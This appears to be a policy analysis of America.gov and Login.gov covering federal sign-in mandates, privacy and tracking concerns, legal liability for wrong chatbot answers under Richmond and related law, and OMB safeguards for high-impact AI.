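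Agencies must offer Login.gov for authentication on websites where members of the public sign in on their own behalf. Congress had already required this, and the memo adds deadlines. If an agency can't comply, its head must personally certify why and share the notice with congressional committees. The rule is stricter for identity verification, where agencies must use Login.gov unless it doesn't meet the needs of a particular service. The Department of War, the intelligence agencies and national security systems are exempt.

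An agency may still keep another sign-in service for people Login.gov can't fully serve, such as Americans abroad with few official records, or to avoid burdening a large group that already uses another service. It must phase out services that meet neither condition and promote Login.gov as the default for new accounts. FedScoop's *Draft OMB memo mandates agency use of Login-dot-gov on government websites* (2026) noted that the draft didn't bar other forms of sign-in, and that federal technology leaders in several administrations had wanted a single sign-on. Robles (2026), in *White House mandates agencies use Login.gov for public-facing websites*, reported that commercial providers could stay.

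The deadlines for agencies to add Login.gov fall well after the promised opening of America.gov's new services. Agencies have until 31 August 2027 for their most heavily used public services, which the government calls high-impact, and until 31 August 2028 for everything else in scope. For most of the next two years, some services could therefore use the shared sign-in while others still use an older one.

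The memo doesn't cover websites used only by people acting for someone else. That matters for Medicare, because adult children often handle a parent's enrolment. If a daughter used her mother's password to do this, it would defeat the purpose of verifying the mother's identity. Agencies may extend Login.gov to such helpers, but the memo doesn't require it.

### One Medicare enrolment, from sign-in to record

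A woman turning 65 in 2027 might want to enrol in Medicare through America.gov. The site does not offer Medicare enrolment yet, so the order of the screens in this example is a guess. The Login.gov steps come from GSA's *Login.gov Privacy Impact Assessment* of 10 March 2026.

A user asks the chatbot when she can enrol, then chooses to apply. America.gov sends her to Login.gov, where she creates an account with an email address and a password. She also sets up a second factor, such as a code sent to her phone.

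If the agency wants proof of identity, the user gives their name, date of birth, home address and Social Security number. They photograph both sides of their driving licence and, where the agency requires it, themselves. Login.gov checks driving licence data with the American Association of Motor Vehicle Administrators and passports with the State Department. Two companies, LexisNexis and Socure, check identities and look for signs of fraud. Each service sends back a pass or fail result with a transaction number, a time and some codes. The user can also finish proving their identity at a post office.

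While she does this, third-party software records details of her device and how she types and moves the mouse, to spot a criminal or a program pretending to be her. Some of this information also goes to reCAPTCHA, Google's tool for telling people from bots.

Login.gov then asks for permission to share her details with the agency, and she agrees by entering her password. The details go to the Social Security Administration. *Digital ID firm partners with CMS to streamline Medicare.gov login*, from Becker's Payer Issues, explains that Medicare enrolment begins there. Social Security reviews her record and handles the application. CMS receives the enrolment and holds her Medicare record from then on. If she later signs in to Medicare.gov to check her claims, Login.gov can confirm her identity without another photograph of her licence.

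| Party | What it could log |
|---|---|
| America.gov | The service she chose, any form she fills in there, and her questions if it stops discarding them |
| Login.gov | Her email address, her device, when she signed in and which agencies received her details |
| LexisNexis and Socure | Her name, address, date of birth, Social Security number, and images of her licence and face |
| Google's reCAPTCHA | Details of her device, and how she types and moves the mouse |
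| Social Security Administration | Her application and her verified identity |
| CMS | Her enrolment and, later, her medical claims |

The table lists what each party could record, though contracts and retention rules limit this. According to GSA, LexisNexis and Socure may keep the identity details for at most a year, unless an investigation is open, and only Login.gov's anti-fraud staff can see them. The two companies don't use data from these checks to develop their models further. Google may be involved twice when she enrols, since it also supplies one of the chatbot's models. Nothing suggests that Google combines the two sets of data, but GSA's contracts should forbid Google from doing so.

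### Whether one sign-in can link separate records

Bureaucracy Times argues, labelling the point as its own inference, that the order can disclaim a records system while requiring an identity service because the two are different things. Agencies would keep their own files, but one credential would give access to all of them. It adds that the order does not specify what logs would be created when the credential is used.

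A single Login.gov credential opens all linked agency services to the account holder, and to a thief who steals the password and second factor. Officials do not get the same access. Running the sign-in service does not let anyone at GSA read a Medicare claim, for example.

The March assessment partly answers the question about logs. Login.gov gives each user a master number, which it doesn't share with the agencies, and a separate number for each agency the user visits. If Social Security and Veterans Affairs compared their lists of these numbers, they would find no matches. The design is sound and shows that Login.gov's builders took the linking problem seriously.

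But along with the number, Login.gov gives each agency the person's email address, which two agencies can use to match their records without asking Login.gov. Where a service requires a verified identity, the agency also gets a Social Security number, which is even better for matching records. Agencies that hold Social Security numbers could compare records long before Login.gov existed. So the separate numbers protect people mainly on services that require no proof of identity, and then only if they give different agencies different email addresses.

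Signing in with Login.gov adds Login.gov's own record of the user's activity. GSA acknowledges that authorised staff can produce a report on an individual's activity, including the latest sign-in and "which agencies a user has used Login.gov to access". The activity logs don't contain email addresses, but a database query can match an email address or phone number to the user's identifying number, which staff can then look up in the logs. They are supposed to do this only for investigating incidents, diagnosing problems and related purposes.

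A shared sign-in can therefore link a person's activity across agencies even when their records stay separate, but the link reveals limited information. A report on the woman might show that she signed in to Social Security in March, Veterans Affairs in April and the government's jobs site in May. A reader could guess that she is near retirement age, has some connection with the armed forces and is looking for work. The report would not show her earnings, her diagnosis or the job she wanted. Most people's lists would be of little interest, but the list could matter a good deal to a federal employee quietly applying elsewhere, or to someone whose contact with a particular agency is sensitive.

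GSA runs both Login.gov and America.gov, and it has yet to explain the design choice that determines which one has this list of the agencies a person visits. If each agency's website sends people to Login.gov to sign in, Login.gov has the list. If people sign in once at America.gov and it passes them along to the agencies, America.gov has the list instead, possibly alongside their questions.

Login.gov is already a system of records under the Privacy Act, because staff can look people up in it, and GSA published the required notice in May 2024. The promise in section 2(c) can still be true, since the order does not create Login.gov and the promise may only mean that nobody will merge the agencies' files. But a central federal database still holds records on the people who sign in, though the Act lets the woman see and correct hers.

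According to the assessment, Login.gov encrypts the personal details in an account so that its own systems can't read them without the user's password. The exceptions are the email address, the phone number used for codes and a hashed Social Security number. Hashing alone does little to protect the Social Security number, because a computer can quickly try all billion possibilities, but Login.gov may well also mix in a secret key to prevent this.

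A second copy of the details also weakens the password protection. Login.gov's anti-fraud team has access to names, addresses, dates of birth and Social Security numbers in a separate encrypted database for up to a year, or longer during an investigation. The March revision of the assessment added this. Users can't lock that copy with a password, because investigators need to read it when the account holder may be an impostor. GSA may also share all or part of the data with other federal agencies and fraud-prevention companies to investigate suspected fraud or respond to a data breach. So the assessment's statement that agencies receive information only with consent describes ordinary sign-ins and has exceptions.

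GSA also has no fixed date for deleting the sign-in logs. It destroys them when "business use ceases", which could mean a month or many years. Setting a firm limit would be one of the easiest ways to reduce the risk, since deleted logs can't be misused.

### The browser identifier in Login.gov's code

Two weeks before America.gov opened, *Login.gov adds persistent browser ID as government pushes universal federal sign-on* (Kimery, 2026), in the trade publication Biometric Update, reported that Login.gov had begun giving browsers a persistent identifier. Login.gov attaches the identifier to analytics that include IP addresses, browser information and other device data. Two days after the launch, *America.gov launches with privacy pledge as Login.gov code raises tracking questions* (Kimery, 2026) discussed the identifier alongside America.gov's privacy pledge.

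The identifier seems to come from a design experiment. The National Design Studio has worked on Login.gov since the summer. Konkel reported in *GSA taps White House design team to revamp Login.gov* (2026) that the aim was to make it easier to use and that GSA would decide which changes to adopt. ClawBeat's *Privacy is a promise. Mechanism is the reality* (2026) describes a cookie named after the studio's experiment. Login.gov reportedly sets it on a first visit, before anyone signs in, with a 20-year expiry date, and keeps it even if the user opts out of the trial design. ClawBeat's piece is an unsigned summary of a forum post, so it is much weaker evidence than Kimery's reporting. But Login.gov publishes its source code, so a programmer could check each detail in an afternoon.

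Experiments of this kind need some identifier, because a team comparing two sign-in pages wants each visitor to see the same version every time. Otherwise the results become muddled. A cookie that expired after a month or two, rather than 20 years, would be enough for nearly any such test. In practice the cookie may not last 20 years, because some browsers, including Chrome, cap a cookie's life at 400 days, although a site can renew it at each visit.

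The identifier contains no name, but it lets Login.gov recognise that the same browser visited on Monday and again on Friday. If a user signs in on Friday, and the log for that event holds both her account number and the browser's identifier, anyone with the log can link Monday's visit to her. Treating a browser as one person can mislead, because a couple who share a laptop would appear as one browser with two accounts, and a library computer as one browser with dozens.

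The Login.gov cookie does not reveal what a visitor asked the chatbot. Browsers return a cookie only to the site that set it, so Login.gov would not learn about her visits to America.gov this way unless America.gov loaded something from Login.gov into its pages. The cookie also stays on one device, and she can delete it. America.gov may therefore be keeping its promise not to track visitors while Login.gov does something that many people would call tracking.

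The March assessment lists the browser, IP address, location, screen resolution and a "device fingerprint", a combination of technical details that can pick out one device among many. It gives fraud prevention as the main reason for collecting this data. It describes the Login.gov data used for analytics as "de-identified", but doesn't mention the studio's experiment or a lasting browser number created for it. A number that analysts can connect to an account after sign-in is hard to describe as de-identified, even if they never make the connection.

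OMB's 2003 guidance tells agencies to assess system changes that create new privacy risks, and a new identifier set before sign-in looks like one. It is unclear whether GSA has updated the assessment since March, or how it has answered Biometric Update's findings. GSA could settle the matter by stating how long the identifier lasts, who can query it and whether it ever appears alongside an account number in the logs.

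### Why critics doubt the limits

Most of the safeguards described so far are policies, which the people who wrote them can change. Section 2(c) is a promise in an executive order, which a president can revoke by signing another order. Such orders also normally state that they give nobody a right to sue.

The same president has pushed in the other direction. The White House's *Stopping Waste, Fraud, and Abuse by Eliminating Information Silos* (2025), an order from March of that year, directed agency heads to give designated officials access to unclassified records and to make sharing between agencies easier, as far as the law allows. Its aim is reasonable, since an agency that cannot see death records may go on paying someone who has died. But a privacy lawyer may see keeping records apart as a safeguard, because it also limits what one official can learn about one person.

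The two orders don't explicitly contradict each other. The government could comply with section 2(c) by never building a central database and still let officials query several agencies' databases in turn, which might have much the same effect on the person concerned.

A dispute over tax records shows how this can happen. In April 2025 the Treasury and the Department of Homeland Security agreed that immigration officers could ask the IRS for the addresses of people they were seeking. The IRS had long encouraged immigrants without legal status to pay tax, and many had given their addresses on the understanding that it kept returns confidential. That summer the IRS supplied tens of thousands of addresses. In November 2025 a federal judge in Washington paused the sharing, finding that it probably broke the law protecting tax information. In February 2026 the federal appeals court there declined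 to block the agreement in a separate case brought by a different group. Both rulings were preliminary and could change on appeal, so neither settled whether the sharing is lawful.

This case did not involve Login.gov, and the America.gov order does not cover tax filing. It is still relevant because information reached officials for a purpose the taxpayers had not expected, even though the IRS kept custody of its records throughout. Tax returns also have stronger legal protection than most federal records. The Privacy Act lets an agency disclose ordinary records without consent when the head of another agency requests them in writing for law enforcement. A history of sign-ins could fall under that exception, though none of this is evidence that anyone has used Login.gov in this way.

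Some on the right are also suspicious. The New American, a magazine linked to the John Birch Society, reported the launch under the headline *Trump Launches America.gov, New “Front Door” to the Digital State* (Kyrylenko, 2026). The phrase “Digital State” echoes an old conservative objection to national identity cards, which applies whoever is president. The worry is that once people need one government credential for benefits, travel and work, officials can make life very difficult by suspending it, and a later administration will inherit that power. America.gov's sign-in is far from such a credential today, since people can still apply on paper, by phone or in person. The objection would be stronger if agencies closed those routes, and M-26-18 does describe them as more costly and often less secure.

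### The case for a shared login

A person who deals with several agencies now often has to keep several accounts and prove the same facts to each. According to OMB's memo, agencies needlessly verify people again, often at significant cost. They also pay companies to confirm details that may already be in the government's own official records. Under Oz's plan, the woman enrolling in Medicare would photograph her licence once and, if she were a veteran, would not have to do it again for Veterans Affairs.

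M-26-18 also tells agencies to use details from Login.gov to fill in forms in advance, where the user consents and the law permits. A form that already has the right name, address and date of birth saves time and prevents typing errors. The memo tells agencies to consider the privacy risks, particularly where people gave the information for a different purpose. Critics have a similar concern, but the memo leaves each agency to judge the risk itself.

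The alternative to Login.gov is often another shared login run by a company. In March, CMS (2026) announced that people creating a Medicare.gov account could choose between Login.gov, ID.me and CLEAR. Becker's Payer Issues reports that ID.me credentials work at 21 federal agencies, 50 state agencies and more than 600 private organisations. Such a company could learn more about someone's life than Login.gov could, because people might use its login for shopping discounts as well as benefits. Social Security alone has 105 million online accounts, and Login.gov and ID.me are central to accessing them, according to *US Social Security becomes major test of digital identity at scale* (Kimery, 2026).

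Kuttner (2026), in *Identity Crisis*, asks why the government contracts out identity checks to a for-profit monopoly when access to public agencies is a basic public function. FedScoop's *Treasury, IRS use of third-party ID verification under fire* (2026) reports that senior Democratic senators Ron Wyden and Elizabeth Warren objected in October to the Treasury's and the IRS's use of ID.me after OMB had made Login.gov the universal sign-on. Some of the administration's critics thus want it to apply its own Login.gov policy more strictly.

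Login.gov lets people sign in without opening an account with a private company or leaving government sites, though LexisNexis and Socure still receive their details. Public ownership also doesn't guarantee honesty. In 2023 GSA's inspector general found that GSA had misled agencies about whether Login.gov met a federal standard for verifying identity. The service is now certified to that standard, including for comparing a selfie with an identity document.

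A shared login probably means fewer successful impersonations but more damage from each. The *Login.gov Program Roadmap* (2025) lists protection from identity theft and consistent anti-fraud practices across agencies among the service's benefits. When every agency checks identity in its own way, a criminal can look for the weakest check. A shared service can also detect that one device has opened 50 accounts in 50 names, which individual agencies might miss. But a thief who does get through can reach more services with one stolen account.

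To notice those 50 accounts, Login.gov has to recognise devices and compare activity across agencies, which is the ability that worries privacy groups. Login.gov is under pressure to expand that ability. Will (2026) reported in *Login-dot-gov explores more device fingerprinting to combat fraud, AI agents and bots* that GSA was researching the market for better protection as fraud attempts grew in "sophistication and volume".

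EPIC, the Electronic Privacy Information Center, objected to parts of this approach after GSA revised its privacy documents in 2024. It asked GSA to use a single fraud-prevention company, consider dropping the analysis of how people type and move, send out fewer Social Security numbers or none, and provide a clear way to appeal when the system flags an honest person. Appeals are particularly important for Medicare, because a delay in enrolment can cost money for life. Software trained on typical users might flag an older applicant with a tremor, a borrowed tablet and a recent change of address. M-26-18 directs agencies to monitor how many people fail or abandon the check, and publishing those figures by age would show whether this happens.

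A different design could remove some of the conflict. The memo gives GSA until late February 2027 to report on opportunities that include verifiable digital credentials. An issuer signs a statement, such as proof that someone is a veteran, and the person keeps it on their phone. They can then show it to an agency, which checks the signature without necessarily contacting the issuer. Login.gov could verify the woman once and issue such a credential without ever learning where she used it. GSA would lose some of its ability to spot fraud across agencies, and the older sign-in would have to remain for people without a suitable phone.

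## Who is responsible when the government gives a wrong answer

Someone who loses a benefit by following a wrong answer from America.gov will usually have to bear the loss, even if they can prove what the chatbot told them. Courts developed this rule in cases about wrong advice from human officials. The leading modern case involves a retired welder who relied on an out-of-date government form.

### The welder and the old form

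Charles Richmond left his job at a Navy facility in San Diego in 1981, when his poor eyesight qualified him for a federal disability pension. He then drove a school bus part-time. He would lose the pension if he earned 80% or more of his old job's current pay. From 1982 to 1985 he stayed below that limit, averaging $12,494 a year, according to the U.S. Supreme Court's *Office of Personnel Management v. Richmond* (1990).

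In 1986 Richmond had a chance to work overtime, so he asked a Navy personnel specialist how much he could earn without losing his pension. The specialist told him that he would lose it only if he reached the earnings limit two years in a row, and gave him a form from the Office of Personnel Management (OPM) with the same rule. But Congress had changed the rule in 1982, and reaching the limit in a single year was now enough to lose the pension. Richmond earned $19,936 in 1986. He checked with the Navy again in January 1987 and got the same wrong answer. OPM then stopped his pension for six months, which cost him $3,993.

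The form was correct when OPM wrote it in 1981. America.gov could mislead someone in the same way if its search found a page that an agency had not updated since the law changed.

The board that hears federal employees' cases rejected Richmond's appeal, noting that he had asked the Navy rather than OPM, which would "presumably" have told him about the change. That assumption is hard to accept, since the outdated form was OPM's own. The government could raise a similar objection against anyone who asked America.gov, which GSA runs, about another agency's rules.

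A federal appeals court sided with Richmond by applying estoppel, a doctrine that can stop someone from going back on a statement that another person has relied on. The Supreme Court reversed that decision by seven votes to two. Justice Anthony Kennedy based the majority opinion on the Appropriations Clause of the Constitution, under which money can leave the Treasury only if a law authorises it. Congress had authorised pensions on terms that denied Richmond his for the six months. Because "courts cannot estop the Constitution", no court could order OPM to pay him, however unfair the result.

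Kennedy also worried that if wrong advice could oblige the Treasury to pay, officials who disliked a limit on benefits could deliberately tell people it didn't apply. The risk is greater with a chatbot, because whoever writes its system prompt could quickly give millions of people the same false promise. Officials could also talk people out of benefits they were due. Kennedy answered that Congress could pass a law to compensate those people.

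Justice John Paul Stevens agreed that Richmond should lose but called the constitutional argument "a red herring". He wrote that Congress appropriates money for whole programmes, not for each payment, so a payment made by mistake still comes from an appropriation. He imagined a disabled serviceman who joins the reserves after a promise that his pension is safe. Officials then call him up briefly to push his earnings over the limit, and he loses the pension for good. Stevens doubted that the majority would apply its rule in such a case.

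### How far the rule reaches

The decision settled the law on claims for public money that no statute allows. The Supreme Court had ruled similarly in 1947, after a government agent wrongly told a farmer that federal insurance covered his whole wheat crop. By 1990, the Court had reversed every finding of estoppel against the government that it had reviewed.

Agencies apply the rule to small claims too. OPM cited *Richmond* in refusing an employee's claim about annual leave. GAO cited it when a federal employee objected to interest on the deposit that earns retirement credit for military service. In that case, though, OPM's instructions let an agency pay interest caused by its own errors if Congress had given it authority to spend money that way.

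The Court left open whether estoppel could succeed when no public money is at stake, as in a dispute over a passport or a permit. Lower courts have generally looked for "affirmative misconduct", which means more than ordinary carelessness, so a chatbot's chance error would be very unlikely to qualify. If GSA knew about a serious error and left it online for months, as New York City did with its chatbot, a claimant would have a better argument but would still probably lose.

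People who can't obtain a lost benefit directly also can't recover the same amount by suing the government for its bad advice. The Federal Tort Claims Act of 1946 lets people sue the United States for many kinds of harm that its employees cause, but it excludes claims arising from misrepresentation, whether careless or deliberate.

The exclusion might not cover everything the 2027 version does. In *Block v. Neal* (1983), the Supreme Court let a woman sue the government for carelessly supervising the construction of her house, because the harm came from the supervision and not from a false statement. Giving someone the wrong deadline looks like misrepresentation, but if America.gov accepts a finished application and then loses it, the applicant could argue that the harm came from careless handling. The applicant would still have to show that state law would hold a private company liable for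 the same mistake, which is often difficult when the loss is purely financial.

A sensible policy argument supports protecting the government from liability. The U.S. Supreme Court warned that liability could produce "not more reliable advice, but less advice", and that people who cannot afford a lawyer would suffer most. This argument applies well to America.gov, because if GSA had to pay for every error, it would have a strong reason to make the chatbot refuse most questions about benefits.

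The Court also reasoned that the government could not expect perfect work from hundreds of thousands of employees across the continent. That argument is weaker for a chatbot, because its operator can test it before release and correct an error for everyone at once. But *Richmond* rests mainly on the Constitution, so even with better software, Congress would have to act to change the result.

### Medicare and Social Security exceptions

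Congress has sometimes helped individuals. In the 1980s, for example, it passed a private law for someone who had missed a deadline after a personnel officer gave out wrong information. It could not do that for thousands of people misled by the same chatbot, so they would need a general exception in law, like the ones Medicare and Social Security have.

The Medicare exception, 42 U.S.C. 1395p(h), covers people who enrolled or failed to enrol because of the "error, misrepresentation, or inaction" of a federal officer, employee or agent. The government can then, but does not have to, open a new enrolment period, change the date coverage starts and adjust the premium, including any penalty. This could remove the lifelong penalty for a retiree misled about COBRA.

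A user would have a better argument that GSA's employees made the error, by publishing a system that gave wrong answers or by failing to correct it, than that the chatbot did. A chatbot is not an officer or employee in any ordinary sense, and "agent" doesn't fit well because American law normally treats an agent as a person or an organisation and a computer program as a tool. The wording covers the whole federal government, so it would not matter that GSA has no role in running Medicare. The government could reply that the site tells users to check important information, and that the user's failure to check caused the loss.

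In 2017, CMS used this power to begin offering relief to people who had kept health plans from the federal insurance Marketplace instead of joining Part B, because they had not received the information they needed to decide. They did not have to name an official who had misled them. If America.gov gave many people the same wrong answer about Part B, CMS could offer similar relief to all of them. Since 2023, CMS has also been able to grant special enrolment periods, case by case, to people who missed the deadline because of conditions outside their control.

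The Social Security exception is narrower. Congress added it in 1989, after the Supreme Court rejected a claim from a woman who applied late because an agency representative wrongly told her she wasn't eligible. Under the regulation, 20 CFR 404.633, Social Security can treat a claim as filed on the date of the wrong answer. The answer must have come from an agency employee, in response to the person's question about eligibility, and must have caused the person not to apply.

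America.gov fits this wording poorly because GSA's employees do not work for the Social Security Administration. A claimant could argue that the chatbot was only repeating an error on Social Security's own page. But the regulation covers people who contacted the agency by phone, in writing or in person, and reading a page through another agency's website is quite different. A claimant would have a stronger argument if the error came from the AI on Social Security's telephone line, which AARP tested. Callers have contacted the right agency, so the dispute would be about whether software can count as its employee.

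No court appears to have ruled on whether either exception covers a chatbot. The table gives the likely position if the person meets the other conditions.

| Source of the wrong answer | Correcting a Medicare enrolment | Backdating a Social Security claim |
|---|---|---|
| Social Security clerk | Possible | Possible |
| Social Security's telephone AI | Arguable | Arguable |
| America.gov | Arguable | Unlikely |
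| A private company's chatbot | No | No |

Under 20 CFR 404.510a, Social Security treats a person as without fault if they accepted an overpayment because an official source gave them wrong information about the benefit rules. That source can be another government agency if the person had good reason to think it was connected with running the benefit. Someone who asked America.gov about their retirement benefit could quite easily argue that they had good reason to think so. If Social Security agreed, it would normally let them keep the money.

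The user would still have to prove what the chatbot told them. For backdated claims, Social Security prefers written evidence, such as a letter to the claimant or its own record of a call, and will not rely on the claimant's word alone. If America.gov does not save conversations, as promised, GSA will have no copy to check. Users who plan to act on an important answer should therefore save the question, the reply and the date. GSA could help without storing anything by offering a digitally signed copy, which would prove that the site produced the text.

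### The Air Canada decision

A Canadian customer had more success against an airline. After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, he asked Air Canada's chatbot about bereavement fares. It told him he could buy a ticket and apply for the discount within 90 days. But under the rule on the page it linked to, passengers could not claim the discount after travelling. Air Canada refused to refund the difference.

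In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims online, ordered the airline to pay Moffatt about C$650 in damages, or C$812 with interest and fees. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers said Air Canada had in effect argued that its chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. He called this "a remarkable submission" and held the airline responsible for everything on its website. He also saw no reason for customers to have to check one part of the site against another.

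The decision in Moffatt v. Air Canada would not help someone claiming an American federal benefit. It does not bind courts even in Canada, and the airline lost because of negligent misrepresentation, which the Federal Tort Claims Act excludes. Air Canada could pay Moffatt from its own funds, while a federal agency needs authority from Congress to pay.

Rivers's reasoning is still useful when an American official has a choice, as with Medicare relief. An official could reasonably conclude that GSA is responsible for what its chatbot writes, and that a link to a correct page does not excuse a wrong answer. This matters because America.gov relies on links and a reminder to double-check.

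### Safeguards for high-impact AI

People have little legal recourse after a mistake, so the rules that might prevent one are more important. The main ones are in OMB's April 2025 memorandum M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*. It sets stricter requirements for "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions or actions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on certain interests. These include civil rights, privacy, health, safety, and access to insurance, employment or important government services. A system can be high-impact even if a human is involved in the decision.

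An agency with a high-impact system must test it under realistic conditions before release and write an assessment of its likely effects. It must then monitor the system, train its operators, provide suitable human oversight, and collect feedback from users and the public. Where appropriate, people harmed by a decision must be able to get a human review or appeal. Agencies had until April 2026 to put these safeguards in place for existing systems. An agency's chief AI officer can waive a requirement in some circumstances, but the agency must report the waiver to OMB and publish a summary.

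The memo appears to still be in force, since there is no sign that OMB has withdrawn it. In August 2026, OPM was still advising agencies on which uses of AI in hiring need closer risk management, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use* (2026). Trump's order renaming AI, the White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), should not change what the memo covers, since the order so far changes only the name. But the president's science adviser had 60 days to propose a legal definition of the new term, according to Bureaucracy Times, and that definition could later affect what the memo covers.

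It is less clear whether the present chatbot is high-impact. The definition refers to "decisions or actions" without limiting them to the government's own. A retiree's decision not to join Medicare materially affects her insurance, and a chatbot's reply may be her main reason for it. If the definition covers decisions like hers, an information-only chatbot could qualify as high-impact whenever it answers questions about eligibility.

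The memo's list of uses that agencies should presume to be high-impact supports a narrower reading, because it consists mostly of things the government does to people, such as deciding applications for benefits. OPM has also read the category narrowly, advising that AI that supports the evaluation of job applicants is probably not high-impact, even though its output can influence who gets hired. GSA could easily take the same view of a chatbot that only explains rules. That reading would be defensible, but it would exempt the chatbot from the required tests even though its mistakes can be expensive.

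The 2027 version may cross the threshold, depending on what the language model does. Copying a name and address into a form would not cross it, because that decides nothing. The model's output would directly affect access to a government service if it classified an application as incomplete, ended the process with a message that the applicant was ineligible, or flagged the applicant as a likely fraudster. Turning a conversation into answers on a form would be a harder case, because an official would make the final decision but might base it on a mistake that neither the official nor the applicant had noticed.

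GSA does not appear to have said publicly whether it classifies America.gov as high-impact AI. Agencies must publish a yearly inventory of most of their AI uses and identify the high-impact ones, so the next inventory may show this. GSA could adopt the safeguards for high-impact AI without classifying America.gov that way. Testing and monitoring would be worthwhile for a service of this size, and an appeal process could start with a button that sends a disputed answer to the agency responsible for the rule.

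### Who controls each part of an answer

Section 2(e) of the America.gov order says the site's AI will be accurate, reliable and transparent. But a wrong answer can involve two agencies, a White House team and a technology company. Unless someone decides who is responsible for what, each could reasonably blame another.

GSA has the broadest responsibility because it operates the site. It controls the contracts and can test the whole system, withdraw a bad answer, choose which pages the chatbot searches and switch to another model. Even when an error started elsewhere, GSA is usually the only body that can stop the chatbot from repeating it the same day.

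The agency in charge of a rule is responsible for the page that explains it. Under the Information Quality Act of 2000, people can ask an agency to correct information it has published. Courts have mostly refused to enforce that law, so a request is worth making but may not succeed. OMB's upcoming instructions on connecting services to America.gov could require agencies to keep the pages behind those services up to date.

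The National Design Studio's position is the least settled. The order that created it, published in the Federal Register (2025), makes it an adviser to agencies, which is also its role on Login.gov. But the studio built America.gov itself, and it is unclear whether its staff can still change the chatbot's system prompt. If they can, GSA may have to answer for a change it did not make. GSA and the studio should record who can edit the prompt and who approves each edit.

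Google and xAI are responsible for supplying models that work as their contracts require. They can fairly be blamed if a model keeps misreading correct government pages, but not if a page is outdated. Their updates could also make the chatbot worse even if GSA changes nothing, so a good contract would require them to notify GSA of updates and give it time to test them.

GSA issued new contract terms for AI suppliers at the start of October. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reports that GSA could use them immediately, before making a formal rule. *GSA memo to set AI-specific acquisition rules* (Robles, 2026) reports that they took effect on 19 October and include changes that some industry groups had requested. America.gov had already opened by then, so its contracts for AI models probably predate the new terms. It is unclear whether GSA has added the terms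 to those contracts.

The suppliers' share of responsibility could grow. On 20 October, Google launched Gemini for government services, which it calls an "agentic solution", meaning software that carries out tasks as well as answering questions. Will (2026), in *Google launches Gemini for government services as new ‘agentic solution’*, reported the launch from a Google event where GSA's administrator, Ed Forst, also discussed America.gov. There is no confirmation that America.gov will use the product. If a supplier's software did submit applications, the contract would need to specify who pays to correct any errors it makes in them.

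A misled user might try to sue Google or xAI, since the Federal Tort Claims Act protects the government but not its contractors. The user would have to show that the company owed them a duty of care despite having no contract with them, and that the model, rather than the search, the instructions or the source page, caused the error. The user would probably need GSA's logs to show the cause, and GSA may not have kept the conversation.

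The government could deliver the transparency part of section 2(e) soonest. Lotz observed that the site's answers carry the government's authority but depend on "models, instructions and guardrails the public can't see". GSA could publish a page listing the office responsible for each part of the chatbot, the latest test results and how to report an error. The page would not give anyone a right to compensation for a wrong answer.

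### Official inquiries so far

No congressional committee or inspector general appears to have announced an inquiry into America.gov by early December 2026. The closest thing to one is an objection from Senators Wyden and Warren, which FedScoop reported a month after America.gov opened, but it concerns ID.me, a different system.

The lack of an inquiry is weak evidence of the site's quality, because audits often take a year or more and the chatbot is just over two months old. GSA's inspector general could examine how GSA tested the site, what its contracts require and who changed its instructions on launch day. The office did similar work for its 2023 findings on Login.gov.

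An inspector general would find it harder to investigate the design studio's decisions, because the studio is part of the White House, which has no inspector general. GSA's inspector general could ask for the studio's messages and would find copies of those sent to GSA staff, but might not be able to make the studio hand over the rest. GAO can investigate across agencies when Congress asks, and a congressional committee can issue subpoenas. Either would be better placed to find out whether GSA or the White House controls what the chatbot tells people.
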